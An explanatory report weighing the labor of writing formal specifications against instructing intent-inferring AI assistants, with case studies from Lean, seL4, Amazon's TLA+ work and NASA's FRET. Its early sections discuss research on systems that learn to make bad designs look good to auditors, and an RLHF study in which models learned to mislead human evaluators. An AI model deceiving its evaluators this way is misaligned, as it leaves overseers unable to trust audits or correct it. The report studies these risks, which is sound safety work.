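# The labor cost of formally specified goals compared with AI assistants that infer intent

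## Two ways to give an AI system a goal, and the objection from cost

The operator of an AI system, meaning the person or team that gives it a goal, can state that goal in two ways. An informal instruction is a sentence or two of ordinary language, like those people type into a chatbot. A formal specification states the goal precisely enough for a machine to check whether a result meets it. It may be a set of tests for a program to pass, a theorem in a language that proof-checking software can read, or a scoring function, which is a program that assigns a number or a pass mark to each result the system proposes.

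An informal instruction leaves most of the task unsaid, so it works only on a system that can fill in the rest from what it has learned about people and their habits. Today's chatbots and coding agents are intent-inferring assistants of this kind. Some AI safety researchers want a different kind of system developed alongside them, one that contains no representation of human preferences, approval, thinking or behavior, or as little as its designers can manage. Such a system would have no basis for guessing what an instruction left out, so someone would have to state each task formally. The common-sense objection is that nobody will pay for that work when they could give an assistant a one-sentence instruction instead.

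### A request with two readings

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove the duplicates from a list of integers. For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or removing every number that appears more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. The example comes from HumanEval, a set of Python exercises for testing code-writing models. As Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues explain in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023), the programmer in the example wants the second result. According to Lahiri, a language model given only the request typically writes one line of Python that keeps one copy of each number. The line runs without error and looks right, but it does not do what the programmer wants.

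To separate the readings formally, Lahiri writes a postcondition, which is an assertion about a function's input and output that must hold whenever the function has run successfully. It has two lines. The first is

`assert all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)`

so every number in the result must occur exactly once in the original list. [1, 2, 3, 4] fails, because it contains a 2 and the original has two of them. The second line,

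`assert all(x in result for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1)`

works in the other direction: every number that occurs exactly once in the original must turn up in the result. Without it, a program could return an empty list every time and pass. (Endres and colleagues print a one-line version that GPT-4 generated, and the empty list does pass it. GPT-4's postcondition for the other reading compares only how many distinct numbers the two lists contain, so a program that returns the list untouched passes, and so would one that returned four unrelated numbers.)

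Lahiri's two lines settle the ambiguity but don't fully specify the task. On the same input, [4, 3, 1] satisfies both lines despite being in the wrong order, and so does [1, 1, 3, 4], which contains a duplicate. Someone has to notice these gaps and write another line or two to close them. The user of an assistant could add half a sentence of English ("drop any number that appears more than once") and would probably get the numbers back in their original order without mentioning order, because that is what people normally want from a list. A system without human models can't make that guess.

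### Why anyone would leave human models out

The case for doing without human models comes largely from *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 post by Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can, and they started from the difficulty of writing human values down. Much safety research avoids this difficulty by having the system learn a model of those values from what people say, do or approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant call these human models, a term that also covers models that imitate human thinking without aiming to capture preferences.

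The post distinguishes what people want, on reflection, from the procedures they use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a design that looks good after limited study. Human models capture the judging procedures. The post's example is a very accurate machine-learned predictor of whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome.

Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about auditing. Suppose engineers want an AGI to design a new city's mass transit system. They are fairly but not completely sure the AGI is safe, so they first run it in a sandbox on data about a made-up city, then on stranger made-up cities. The designs look sensible and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the engineers should go ahead and build depends a good deal on whether the AGI contains human models. If it doesn't, a design that looks good to people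 probably looks good because it is good, since the AGI had little else to optimize for. If it does, the search may have drifted toward whatever wins people's approval, which is also the only test the engineers have.

The audit's value depends on the probability that a design is good given that it looks good. In an invented example, half of all candidate designs are good, and good ones always look good. If one bad design in ten also looks good, the probability is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If the system is skilled at making bad designs look good, and nine in ten do, the probability drops to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45), or about 53%. That is close to the 50% the engineers started with, so they learn almost nothing from the audit.

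Even when a system has no human models, engineers still select for designs that fool them if they reject designs they dislike and debug the system until they like the results. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts once per round of debugging rather than throughout the system's own search.

Some experimental evidence supports the worry, though indirectly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for each answer, and compared an imperfect reward with an oracle that rewarded actual correctness. Under the imperfect reward, the models became better at persuading human evaluators even when the answers were wrong. Under the oracle, correctness went up while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose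 much less. On reading questions, the oracle-trained models explained their answers so unconvincingly that evaluators tended to mark themselves unsure. But both sets of models had learned from human text, so both contained knowledge of people. The experiment is therefore evidence about the effect of rewarding answers that look right, but it doesn't test how much more would be gained by also removing that knowledge.

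The other reason Kumar and Garrabrant give at length is bugs. Engineers with a correct theory of safe AI might still implement it badly and build a system that pursues some objective without limit. In that case, Kumar and Garrabrant would rather the objective were abstract puzzle-solving than anything close to human preferences. In their toy example, a flipped sign turns a system for satisfying people's preferences into one for frustrating them. A good psychological model of people also makes manipulation easier, and a system that accurately encodes what people care about gives hostile outsiders something to threaten. Kumar and Garrabrant also raise two concerns they consider more speculative. A detailed model of a person might itself be capable of suffering, and it might contain subsystems with goals of their own, though they expect the second risk to be only slightly higher with human models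 than without.

### What they concede

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge several drawbacks, two of which bear on labor cost. Under "Usefulness" they grant that it isn't obvious how to put a system without human models to good use. Human preferences provide information about which behavior is useful, so a designer who does without them has to get that information another way. Proving theorems and manufacturing things atom by atom, for example, are well-specified tasks that have little to do with people, but it is unclear how anyone would use a system that is superb at either to bring about a better future. Someone must first turn useful tasks into well-specified ones that don't depend on human models, and Kumar and Garrabrant say this must be done "either solely by humans or by systems that do not model humans."

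That condition is more restrictive now than it was in 2019. The obvious way to save labor today is to have a language model draft the specification, as Endres and colleagues did with GPT-4, but a language model trained on human writing almost certainly contains models of humans. Taken literally, the condition forbids using one, so people would have to draft the specification themselves.

The other difficulty appears under the heading "Specification Competitiveness / Do What I Mean". Explicit objectives are fragile because people leave out things they care about, as Lahiri's two lines leave out order. This is one reason researchers have moved toward indirect specifications, which leave the machine to figure out more of the task. Kumar and Garrabrant find it hard to see how anyone could automate the step from a vague task to a correct specification without modeling humans.

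Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that even their own transit example seems difficult to specify without modeling humans at all. People ride the trains, so a serious specification of a good network would have to cover when they travel, how far they will walk to a station and what makes them give up and drive. Kumar and Garrabrant don't present their arguments as decisive. They call for more research on designs without human models, alongside the research that relies on them. They also want each project to decide early whether to model humans, because they think it should be done very well or not at all.

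### The objection

Nowhere does the post estimate what all this specifying would cost. The objection from cost fills the gap, and stated exactly it goes like this. A human-model-free system can take on a task only after someone has formalized it. Formalizing takes expert time. Instructing an intent-inferring assistant to do the same task takes almost none. Operators who have the choice will therefore pick the assistant, and designs without human models lose on cost, whatever their advantages in safety. (Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who has debated human models with Garrabrant, has made related points about bits of information and about competition.)

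Hardly anyone disputes the mild version of this objection, that having to write formal specifications is a drawback a designer should weigh against the benefits. Kumar and Garrabrant already grant that much. The stronger version at issue here treats the difference in labor as enough to rule the designs out without any weighing. For that to hold, the difference has to be large on the tasks for which someone would want such a system, and it has to remain large after counting all the work an assistant leaves to its user. "Almost none" counts only the labor of typing the instruction. The user who wanted [1, 3, 4] and got a program that returns [1, 2, 3, 4] must also either check the program or live with the mistake.

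### Specifying, validating and proving

The labor cost of even the formal approach is hard to estimate, because people use "formalizing" for three different jobs. Specifying is writing the goal in a form that a machine can check. Validating is making sure that the specification matches what the operator meant. Proving is showing that a particular result meets the specification. Software engineers often settle for weaker verification, such as testing a finite number of inputs or checking assertions while the program runs.

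Lahiri insists on separating specification from verification, and points out that even the best verification tools can't be used until someone has written a specification. Software can't fully validate that specification by itself. It can check code against a postcondition, but only the user can say whether the postcondition is right, because the intention it should match exists only in the user's head. Whether [4, 3, 1] is a bug or a correct answer depends on what the user intended, and neither line of Lahiri's postcondition contains that information.

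In a recent case from mathematics, specifying the goal and achieving it were separate jobs. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Nobody had to write a new specification for it, because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis.

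*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the certificate from the Lean and Mathlib communities that followed a day later, gives separate reasons for trusting the proof and the statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib, and several proof checkers accepted the result. These mechanical checks are the grounds for trusting the proof, while the statement is trusted because experts in Lean and in number theory had read it carefully.

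Getting that statement into the library had been a separate project. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, report on building the theory of the zeta function and related functions in Mathlib. Stating the hypothesis required definitions that ran to thousands of lines. A library like this provides the formal vocabulary for a goal, and someone has to build it before anyone can state the goal.

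During validation, outside experts then saw that the first version of the statement might have been trivially false. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the library puts a placeholder there. If that placeholder were zero, the function would have a zero at 1, which is off the line where the hypothesis puts them. A proof checker would not have detected this error and would have accepted a disproof of the faulty statement.

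Published estimates of the labor of formalization often combine stating a theorem with proving it. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, a 2025 article on proof checkers in the German science magazine, the mathematician Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn says that formalizing a one-page textbook proof takes several days, if not weeks, even when all the concepts it uses are already in the computer. His estimate covers putting a whole proof into code. An operator who wants a system to find the proof needs the statement and some assurance that it is the right one, and when the vocabulary exists the statement may be a few lines long. Counting van Doorn's weeks as the operator's labor would include work that the system does. It is just as easy to underestimate the labor by counting only the few lines that state the Riemann hypothesis, and leaving out the thousands of lines they depend on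 and the work of the experts who read the first version closely enough to worry about s = 1.

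## What counts as the cost of specifying a task

In a 2019 reply to Kumar and Garrabrant, Rohin Shah argued that an AI system needs a great deal of information to find the behavior its operator wants. The system could behave in an enormous number of ways, the operator wants only one or a small group of them, and each bit of information about what the operator wants halves the possibilities that remain. Shah counts even a general preference for plans that disturb little else in the world as a few bits of information. But the system must not infer more from such information than it conveys, and Shah worries that a system that treated a mild preference for low impact as a complete description of its goal would never do anything.

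On this view, the most useful systems will be those that correctly interpret the most bits of information about what people want. Such a system understands people well, so it contains a human model, perhaps an implicit one. Shah expects a ceiling on how useful a system can be without a human model, because it has fewer bits to go on. He allows that tools working to a formal specification might not need to model people, but he expects a ceiling on their usefulness too.

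Shah's argument was about performance, but it becomes one about labor when someone tries to supply the missing bits by hand. Under Kumar and Garrabrant's condition, those bits have to come from people or from systems that don't model people, and the obvious person to ask is the operator.

### A toy case with 1,024 readings

Suppose an instruction has 1,024 readings, and the system assigns them equal probability. Since 1,024 is 2 to the power 10, the operator has to supply 10 bits of information to identify the right reading, which amounts to ten yes-or-no answers that each halve the list.

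Now give the same instruction to an assistant that knows enough about people to put 90% of its probability on one reading, with the other 10% spread evenly over the remaining 1,023. The uncertainty left over is the entropy of that distribution, which is roughly the average number of bits the operator still has to supply:

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1,023/0.1) ≈ 0.14 + 1.33 = 1.47 bits

Context has supplied the other 8.5 bits. That figure is an average over two very different cases. Nine times in ten, the obvious reading is right and the operator only has to confirm it. One time in ten, it is wrong, and the operator still has to supply about ten bits, as they would if the system had no context. An assistant that asks about the obvious reading first, and repeatedly halves the list of other readings if the answer is no, needs about two questions on average. An assistant that never asks saves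 the operator from answering those questions but gets the task wrong one time in ten.

A system without human models wouldn't start from 1,024 equally likely readings, since knowledge of the subject alone would rule some out. The task itself may contain further clues. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them. But a system that used those clues would be starting to model people, so to avoid this, its designers have to give up some bits of information that an assistant can infer without being told.

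### A lower bound on the bits

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a similar theorem. A designer encodes some of their preferences in a message. A very capable agent uses the message to build a reward function, which assigns a value to every outcome, and then maximizes that reward. The message must contain at least as many bits as the reward function reveals about the designer's true preferences, a quantity called mutual information. The theorem gives the minimum mutual information needed to keep the agent's results above a chosen safety threshold.

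The minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows with the number of bits needed to identify a single safe outcome. The second is 1/p, where p is the highest chance a capable agent would have of bringing about any particular outcome if it tried. Since any one safe outcome is probably out of reach, the designer in effect has to list many alternatives. Marklund and colleagues consider a coding agent that runs a company's software, where an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

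The theorem covers rewards learned from human feedback as well as rewards written in code, so an assistant trained to maximize a fixed reward is subject to the same bound. The paper suggests two remedies. One is to have the agent keep learning the designer's preferences as it works, which would favor systems that model people. The other is to limit the agent's capabilities. The basic theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, which is a poor description of human preferences. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement would still be prohibitive.

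### Bits are not hours

Neither argument puts a price on a bit. To see how much that matters, put invented numbers into the theorem: a safety threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 for an agent maximizing an arbitrary reward, and p equal to one in a million. The first factor is

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.3 bits

and the bound is about 2.3 million bits. That is less than 300 kilobytes, which a laptop can send in under a second. A person who had to decide the bits individually, at one per second, would need 27 days without sleep.

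Real specifications contain both kinds of bit. An operator can supply millions of bits by typing the name of a folder that holds ten thousand past results. Whether order matters in a list with its duplicates removed is a single bit, but the hard part is noticing the question. The worry about the zeta function's placeholder value at s = 1 also came down to a yes-or-no question, and it took specialists to think of it.

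In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) separate the information a clarifying question provides from the effort of answering it. They represent an ambiguous request as the set of solutions that meet every requirement stated so far, and they score a question by its expected information gain minus the cost of getting an answer. If the remaining solutions are equally likely, the best yes-or-no question cuts the set in half. A question with more possible answers can provide more information. At the extreme, an assistant could list every remaining solution and ask the user to pick one, which would settle the matter in one turn but force the user to examine them all.

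The same trade-off appeared in their programming experiments, where some questions asked whether a proposed test was right and others asked what the output should be for a given input. The second kind could be more informative, but Kobalczyk and colleagues expect it to take more mental effort to answer. They didn't measure that effort, and instead used a correct program to supply the answers and treated every question as equally demanding. People also sometimes give wrong answers or don't know. The method in *Asking What Matters* (2026) allows for this in software work by looking for the question that would help the task most among those the user can answer.

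Many details of a task aren't worth specifying. Dennis (2023), in *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims*, compares a specification to a JPEG image, which drops detail the viewer won't miss. To get a humanoid robot to walk across a room, the designer has to specify something about gravity and friction, but can leave out the position and color of every bicycle in France. In another example, a car with no brakes is rolling downhill toward a cliff, and the driver can steer into a wall after 200 meters or another after 800. The driver should steer into the first wall because the car is getting faster, even though its speed, the slope and its safety features are unspecified.

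Bits that matter can still differ in value. Dennis imagines a test with two true-or-false questions, worth 10 points and 3 points. Each answer is one bit. Telling a guesser the first answer raises their expected score by 5 points, and the second raises it by 1.5. If either correct answer earned the full 10 points, the second would be worth nothing to someone who already had the first. Likewise, if the 1,024 readings come from ten yes-or-no details and the operator would accept either answer for seven of them, three bits are enough.

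Dennis divides the loss from an imperfect specification into two parts. Misspecification error is the loss that would disappear if someone corrected every false claim in the specification without adding new ones. Underspecification error is the loss that would remain, which comes from what the designer left out. A sensible designer starts with the most valuable claims and the ones that are easy to get right, so later claims help less and are more likely to be wrong. Dennis recommends stopping when the next claim would add more misspecification error than the underspecification error it removes. An operator who follows this advice has to supply far fewer bits than a full description of the task would need.

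### An accounting model

A usable comparison therefore has to count both hours of work and the cost of mistakes. Alan Blackwell, a computer scientist at Cambridge, built an early model of this sort to explain when people bother to program. In *First Steps in Programming*, he measures everything in units of attention: what a person invests in writing a program, what it saves later, and the risk that it saves nothing or makes extra work. In his example, someone has to correct a repeated spelling error in a document. Correcting it by hand is dull but fairly safe. A search-and-replace command takes more thought at the start, and it may miss cases with a capital letter or a different word ending, or change text that was fine. His simulated user reads part of the document first to judge whether the command is worth the trouble.

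The model below is this report's own. It replaces Blackwell's manual route with an assistant that infers intent, and compares the expected cost of using each system N times on the same kind of task.

Formal route: w(V + S + K + N·u) + N·pF·L

A: w·N·(q + r) + N·pA·L

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| w | Hourly wage of the people doing the work |
| V | Hours to build the formal vocabulary |
| S | Hours to write the formal statement |
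| K | Hours to validate the statement and revise it |
| u | Hours of human work each time the operator uses the finished specification |
| q | Hours per use spent instructing the assistant and answering its questions |
| r | Hours per use spent reviewing and reworking what it produces |
| pF, pA | Chance per use that the result misses what the operator meant and nobody notices, on the formal route and with the assistant |
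| L | Cost to the operator of one such miss |

The operator spends the time in V, S and K once, and the time in every other term at each use. In Lahiri's example, V is zero because Python already has lists and a way to count their elements, and S is the time it takes to write two lines. K is the time someone spends discovering that [4, 3, 1] and [1, 1, 3, 4] both pass and adding lines to exclude them. If nobody discovers this, the gap adds to pF. Neither side includes the time a machine spends searching for a result or proving it correct, because that isn't human labor. The model also leaves out the dangers that made Kumar and Garrabrant wary of human models, because the objection from cost is supposed to succeed whatever those dangers are.

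Clarification belongs in q because it takes the user's time. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, treat working out the user's task as a separate stage that comes before doing it. They score an assistant on how highly it ranks the right specification when it stops asking, and deduct a fixed amount for every turn of conversation. They also distinguish assistants that are wrong but still uncertain from those that are confidently wrong. A confidently wrong assistant that starts work early keeps q low, but its mistake adds to r if the user catches it and to pA if not.

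### The break-even number of uses

To find where the two routes cost the same, set the expressions equal, collect the terms that contain N on one side and divide by w:

V + S + K = N × [(q + r) − u + (pA − pF)L/w]

Dividing by the bracket gives the break-even number of uses:

N* = (V + S + K) / ((q + r) − u + (pA − pF)L/w)

L/w is the cost of a miss expressed in hours of work, so the denominator is the number of hours the specification saves the operator per use. If the denominator is positive, the formal route becomes cheaper after N* uses.

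If the denominator is zero or negative, there is no break-even point. Each use of the specification then takes at least as much labor as a use of the assistant, so the operator never recovers the hours spent setting it up. This can happen when the assistant's work is quick to review and its mistakes take little time to fix, or when the specification is more likely to be wrong than the assistant's guess. Even if the denominator is positive, the task may not come up N* times. Specifying a task that comes up once reduces total labor only if V + S + K is smaller than the saving from a single use.

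The claim that assistants have near-zero specification cost is about q. Even if q is zero, the denominator is r − u + (pA − pF)L/w, which is positive whenever reviewing the assistant's work and absorbing its unnoticed mistakes cost more than the same items on the formal route. The assistant is cheaper at every number of uses only if q + r + pA·L/w is no larger than u + pF·L/w, and a small q doesn't guarantee that. Comparing q with V + S + K is also misleading for any recurring task, because the operator incurs q every time.

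The symbols also depend on each other. A user who accepts everything the assistant produces reduces r to zero but raises pA. Another hour of review is worthwhile if it reduces pA·L by more than w, and an extra hour on K is worthwhile if it reduces N·pF·L by more than w. Because a correction to the specification applies to every later use, operators who expect to use a specification often should validate it more thoroughly. An error they miss also applies to every later use, so although the expected loss is still N·pF·L, the operator may lose nothing or lose L repeatedly.

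V is the hardest term to assign to any one operator, because many operators can share a vocabulary. Anyone who states the Riemann hypothesis in Lean today can use Mathlib's definitions, but the first people to state it in Lean had to write any that were missing.

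## Formalizing engineering tasks: effort in software, hardware and design

Few engineering projects record how long people spent stating what the product should do. A team in Sydney did so for seL4, an operating-system kernel it designed and verified between 2005 and 2009. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can damage anything on the machine. seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is small for a kernel but was about as much as anyone could hope to prove correct at the time.

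### Building and proving the seL4 kernel

Most earlier projects did not get as far as proving the code of a practical kernel correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) mentions a UCLA project from the late 1970s that, in 5 person-years, finished 90% of its specification but only 20% of its proofs.

The Sydney team described their kernel at three levels. The abstract specification covers what the kernel does in response to every request a program can make, including the error messages. The executable specification adds how the kernel does it, and the C code is the kernel itself. For example, a kernel must select which waiting thread (a strand of a running program) gets the processor next. The abstract specification allows any thread that is ready to run. The executable specification narrows this to a search through queues in order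 of priority, and the C code carries out the search with pointers and arrays.

The team then used the proof checker Isabelle to prove that the executable specification does only what the abstract one allows, and that the C code does only what the executable one allows. They wrote the abstract specification by hand. For the executable one, the kernel's developers wrote a working prototype in the programming language Haskell, and software translated it into Isabelle.

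According to *seL4*, a journal article by the team, the abstract specification, prototype and C code together took about 30 person-months, and the proof took about 20 person-years. Klein and colleagues' later effort table breaks down these totals. The right-hand column is this report's addition.

| Work | Effort | Needed to state the goal? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract specification | 4 person-months | Yes |
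| Haskell prototype | 2 person-years | No, though it helped settle what the kernel should do |
| Translator for the executable specification | 3 person-months | No |
| C code | 2 person-months | No |
| Reusable frameworks, proof tools and libraries | 9 person-years | Partly |
| Proof linking the abstract and executable specifications | 8 person-years | No |
| Proof linking the executable specification and the C code | 3 person-years | No |

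The rows add up to about 22.7 person-years, and the abstract specification accounts for 1.5% of that.

While linking the abstract specification to the executable one, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half related to bugs in the design or its algorithms, such as a missing check on input from a user's program or an assumption that was too strong to hold while the kernel was running. The other half made the proof easier. Work on the C code led to another 78 changes to the two specifications, 34 of which added limits that users of the kernel would need to know, such as the maximum size of an identifier. The effort table has no row for revising the specification, so the 8 person-years for the first proof probably include some of that labor.

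The effort needed to change the finished kernel varied widely. One new system call, which bundled a short sequence of existing calls, took a day to design and build and less than a person-week to re-prove. Adding interrupts and virtual memory took several person-months to build and 1.5 to 2 person-years to re-prove. The proof effort was most out of proportion to the code change for reply capabilities, which are single-use permissions to answer a message. Adding them changed less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions that proofs throughout the kernel relied on, and repairing those proofs took about a person-year.

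The team also had to do extra work because its specification deliberately left some choices open, such as which ready thread runs next. This had been sensible when the goal was to prove correctness. After 2009, the team set out to prove that seL4 can stop one program from learning another's secrets. A specification that allows any ready thread to run next also allows a kernel that chooses according to a secret, and another program could then work out the secret from the order in which threads run. Klein and colleagues report that changing the scheduler took 1.8 person-months, and removing such free choices from the abstract specification and updating the existing proofs took 18.5. The new confidentiality proofs took another 20.4.

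### How much of this was the cost of stating the goal

People often quote a total of about 25 person-years for the seL4 kernel. NICTA (2009), the Australian research center where the team worked, gave this figure in a presentation, with 2 person-years for the Haskell design, 12 for verifying the kernel and 10 for formal frameworks, plus a few months for the C code. This total greatly overstates the effort needed to give a machine a formal goal, because an operator who wanted an AI system to build the kernel would supply the abstract specification and ask for code with a proof. The system would then design the kernel, write the C and prove it correct.

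Four person-months is too low, though, because it leaves out the team's work defining in Isabelle what C programs do, down to how bytes in memory represent a number. A theorem about C code can't be stated without that definition. The 9 person-years for frameworks and tools include this work, but they also include software for automating proofs. In the accounting model, the work belongs in V, the effort spent on the formal vocabulary. Later projects can reuse the definition. The team expected verifying a second kernel by the same method to take 6 person-years of proof instead of 20.

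The specification also drew on the prototype. Two person-years of design had already settled many questions about what the kernel should do, and an operator without a prototype would have to settle them some other way. Counting all of the prototype work as specification work, a generous assumption, brings the total to 28 person-months. The effort of stating the goal for seL4 was therefore between 4 and 28 person-months, plus the revisions and an unknown share of the 9 person-years.

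AI has been making the proof itself much cheaper. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 separate proof goals with an existing AI agent would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million. The estimate is extrapolated from an average of $12.60 per benchmark problem, and the paper's purpose is to lower that cost. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), an agent turned a human-written proof into 1,938 lines of Isabelle for $139 in model use. The human labor of reviewing the result was harder to quantify.

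These savings begin after someone has stated the theorem. The prover in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), which works on seL4 itself, takes a theorem and its surrounding definitions as input and returns a proof. With a good enough prover, most of the person-year spent on reply capabilities would disappear, because the team spent it repairing proofs. The 4 person-months would remain, and so would much of the work of revision. When a proof fails because the specification and the design disagree, the failure doesn't show which of them is wrong. Someone has to decide what the kernel ought to do, and roughly half of the 500 changes in the first stage of the proof involved bugs of this sort. (An AI system might draft the specification too, but that raises the problem of human models again.)

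The specification work that remains grows with the system. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues compared the parts of seL4 and found that specification length rose in proportion to code length, while proof length rose with roughly the square of the size of the statement proved. Human effort rose in proportion to proof length. If the pattern holds for whole systems, doubling a system's size doubles the work of specifying it and quadruples the work of proving it correct. Klein and colleagues caution that they measured size differently across these comparisons, so the link between specification length and effort is suggestive rather than established. If it holds, machine provers would save the most labor on large systems, which also have the longest specifications.

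### Hardware, where software already does much of the proving

Chip designers have had good automatic provers for years. These include model checkers, programs that explore the states a design can reach and report any that break a stated rule. Min, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theory-Level Autoformalization* that because mature tools like these usually handle the proving, the bottleneck in hardware verification is formalizing the specification.

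If they are right, software will follow the same pattern as hardware as proofs become easier to produce. But Min and colleagues make this claim in passing, in a paper that calls for more research on automatic formalization, and they give no breakdown of labor to support it. They do list the durations of several large projects, including ISA-Formal, which started in 2011 and used model checkers on hardware for five years. That is calendar time for the whole project, with no separate figure for specification, so it doesn't show where the bottleneck was.

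Intel's experience fits the claim but is only one case. Its engineers wrote specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how a system may behave over time, and checked designs before anyone wrote the detailed hardware code. *Industrial Use of TLA+*, a page on the website of the language's inventor, Leslie Lamport, includes an account of one such design. In the areas checked this way, only one microarchitecture bug turned up in the finished silicon. According to the account, the engineers missed it because they had accepted an unfounded claim that the logic would never interact with certain protocols. More computing power for the model checker wouldn't have helped, because the specification didn't include that interaction.

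### Two weeks at Amazon

Some of the most encouraging figures for TLA+ come from Amazon Web Services. In *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services*, Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2014) report using it on ten large systems. Engineers at every level of seniority learned the language from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks, some of them working evenings and weekends. The specifications they list range from 102 to 939 lines.

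The longest specification describes how DynamoDB, a database service, copies data between machines and recovers when some of them fail. Tim Rath, who had designed these mechanisms, learned TLA+ and wrote the specification in a couple of weeks. A model checker running on ten servers then found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose customers' data. The shortest such sequence had 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had not uncovered the problem.

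*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, the 2015 version of the article, describes two of Rath's colleagues who took about as long. Fan Zhang wrote two versions of a specification for a network algorithm in a couple of weeks, and the checker found two bugs. Bogdan Munteanu spent two weeks learning the language and specifying an algorithm with a known bug that had taken months of testing to surface. The checker found that bug in seconds, and then found that the team's planned fix didn't work.

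Two weeks is partly an overestimate of the time needed just to state a goal. It includes learning the language, and a TLA+ specification usually describes both the properties the engineers want and the design that is supposed to have them. An operator who wanted an AI system to invent the design could leave it out, but would still have to describe the environment, including every way that messages can go missing and machines can crash. On the other hand, an outsider would have needed longer than Rath, who was specifying his own design and didn't have to find out what anyone else wanted.

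The specifications also left a good deal out. The usual properties are safety properties, such as never losing data the system has agreed to store, and liveness properties, such as eventually answering every request. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a database satisfies that property however long it takes to answer. TLA+ can express a deadline, but the engineers left it out because Amazon's networks and operating systems can't guarantee one. They also missed a liveness bug in one data structure because they hadn't checked liveness there. The method also didn't show that the code running on Amazon's servers matched the design the engineers had checked.

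The specification left out slow responses, which turned out to be a serious omission. If a server pauses briefly, its clients may give up and resend their requests. The extra load can slow the server further until the service is effectively down, even though it has broken no rule in the specification. According to Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, failures in which a system can't recover from such an overload by itself are among the most important causes of cloud outages. Amazon's engineers now study these failures with simulations.

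Brooker and Desai also qualify the two-week figure. When Amazon extended TLA+ beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled to learn it and become productive. The early figures came mostly from people who had sought the method out. Many Amazon teams now use P, an existing language that Amazon has developed further since 2019. In P, engineers describe a system as state machines that send each other messages, which is closer to how they already think about their services.

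The company evidently still thought the labor worthwhile. A search of its code found more than 100 TLA+ models, according to slides from Amazon Web Services (2023). One reason is that specifications can be reused. When Rath later added a way to move data between data centers, he quickly extended his old specification, and the checker found a bug in the new design. Amazon also compares logs from running systems with P specifications, which helps detect differences between the design and the code. In the accounting model, the labor of writing a specification is spread over all these uses.

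### Requirements for an aircraft

Aerospace engineers often start from requirements in ordinary English. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets them write in a restricted form of English that software can translate into logic. In *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*, Pressburger, Katis and colleagues used FRET to write 53 requirements for a planned electric aircraft that takes off on vertical rotors and cruises on wings. This took eight months of part-time work, including regular meetings with the researchers designing the controls. The team also improved FRET during that time and doesn't report hours, so the effort in person-months can't be calculated.

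Much of the work was on the landing sequence, in which the aircraft passes from wing-borne flight through two intermediate modes to hovering on its rotors. Pressburger and colleagues started from a diagram of the speeds at which each change should happen. They wrote a requirement for every change, then used the software to check whether any system could satisfy them all and to see how such a system might behave.

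One of the resulting examples had the aircraft switch from wings to rotors at about 120 knots, skipping both intermediate modes. The requirements specified when a mode had to change but not that it should otherwise stay the same. Another gap appeared when the researchers added wind of up to 30 knots. Hovering mode required a ground speed of no more than 20 knots. With a 30-knot tailwind, an aircraft with zero airspeed moves over the ground at 30 knots, so they expected the software to report that landing was impossible. After about a minute, it reported that landing was possible, because the requirements allowed negative airspeed and the aircraft could therefore satisfy them by flying backwards.

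When they required an airspeed of at least zero, the task became impossible, as they had first expected, and it became possible again when they limited the wind to 20 knots. They also created one template for the rules about staying in a mode and another for changing modes, which together produced 26 of the 53 requirements. Templates like these are one way the labor per requirement falls as a project goes on.

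These gaps differ from the one in Lahiri's list example, where the missing information was whether a person wants the numbers in their original order. Aerodynamics alone is enough to establish that this aircraft can't fly backwards at speed, and human-model-free systems are allowed to use physics. A system with that knowledge could therefore save its operator from writing down some of what Pressburger and colleagues had to specify, without modeling anyone, as long as its designers gave it a way to apply the knowledge to an incomplete specification.

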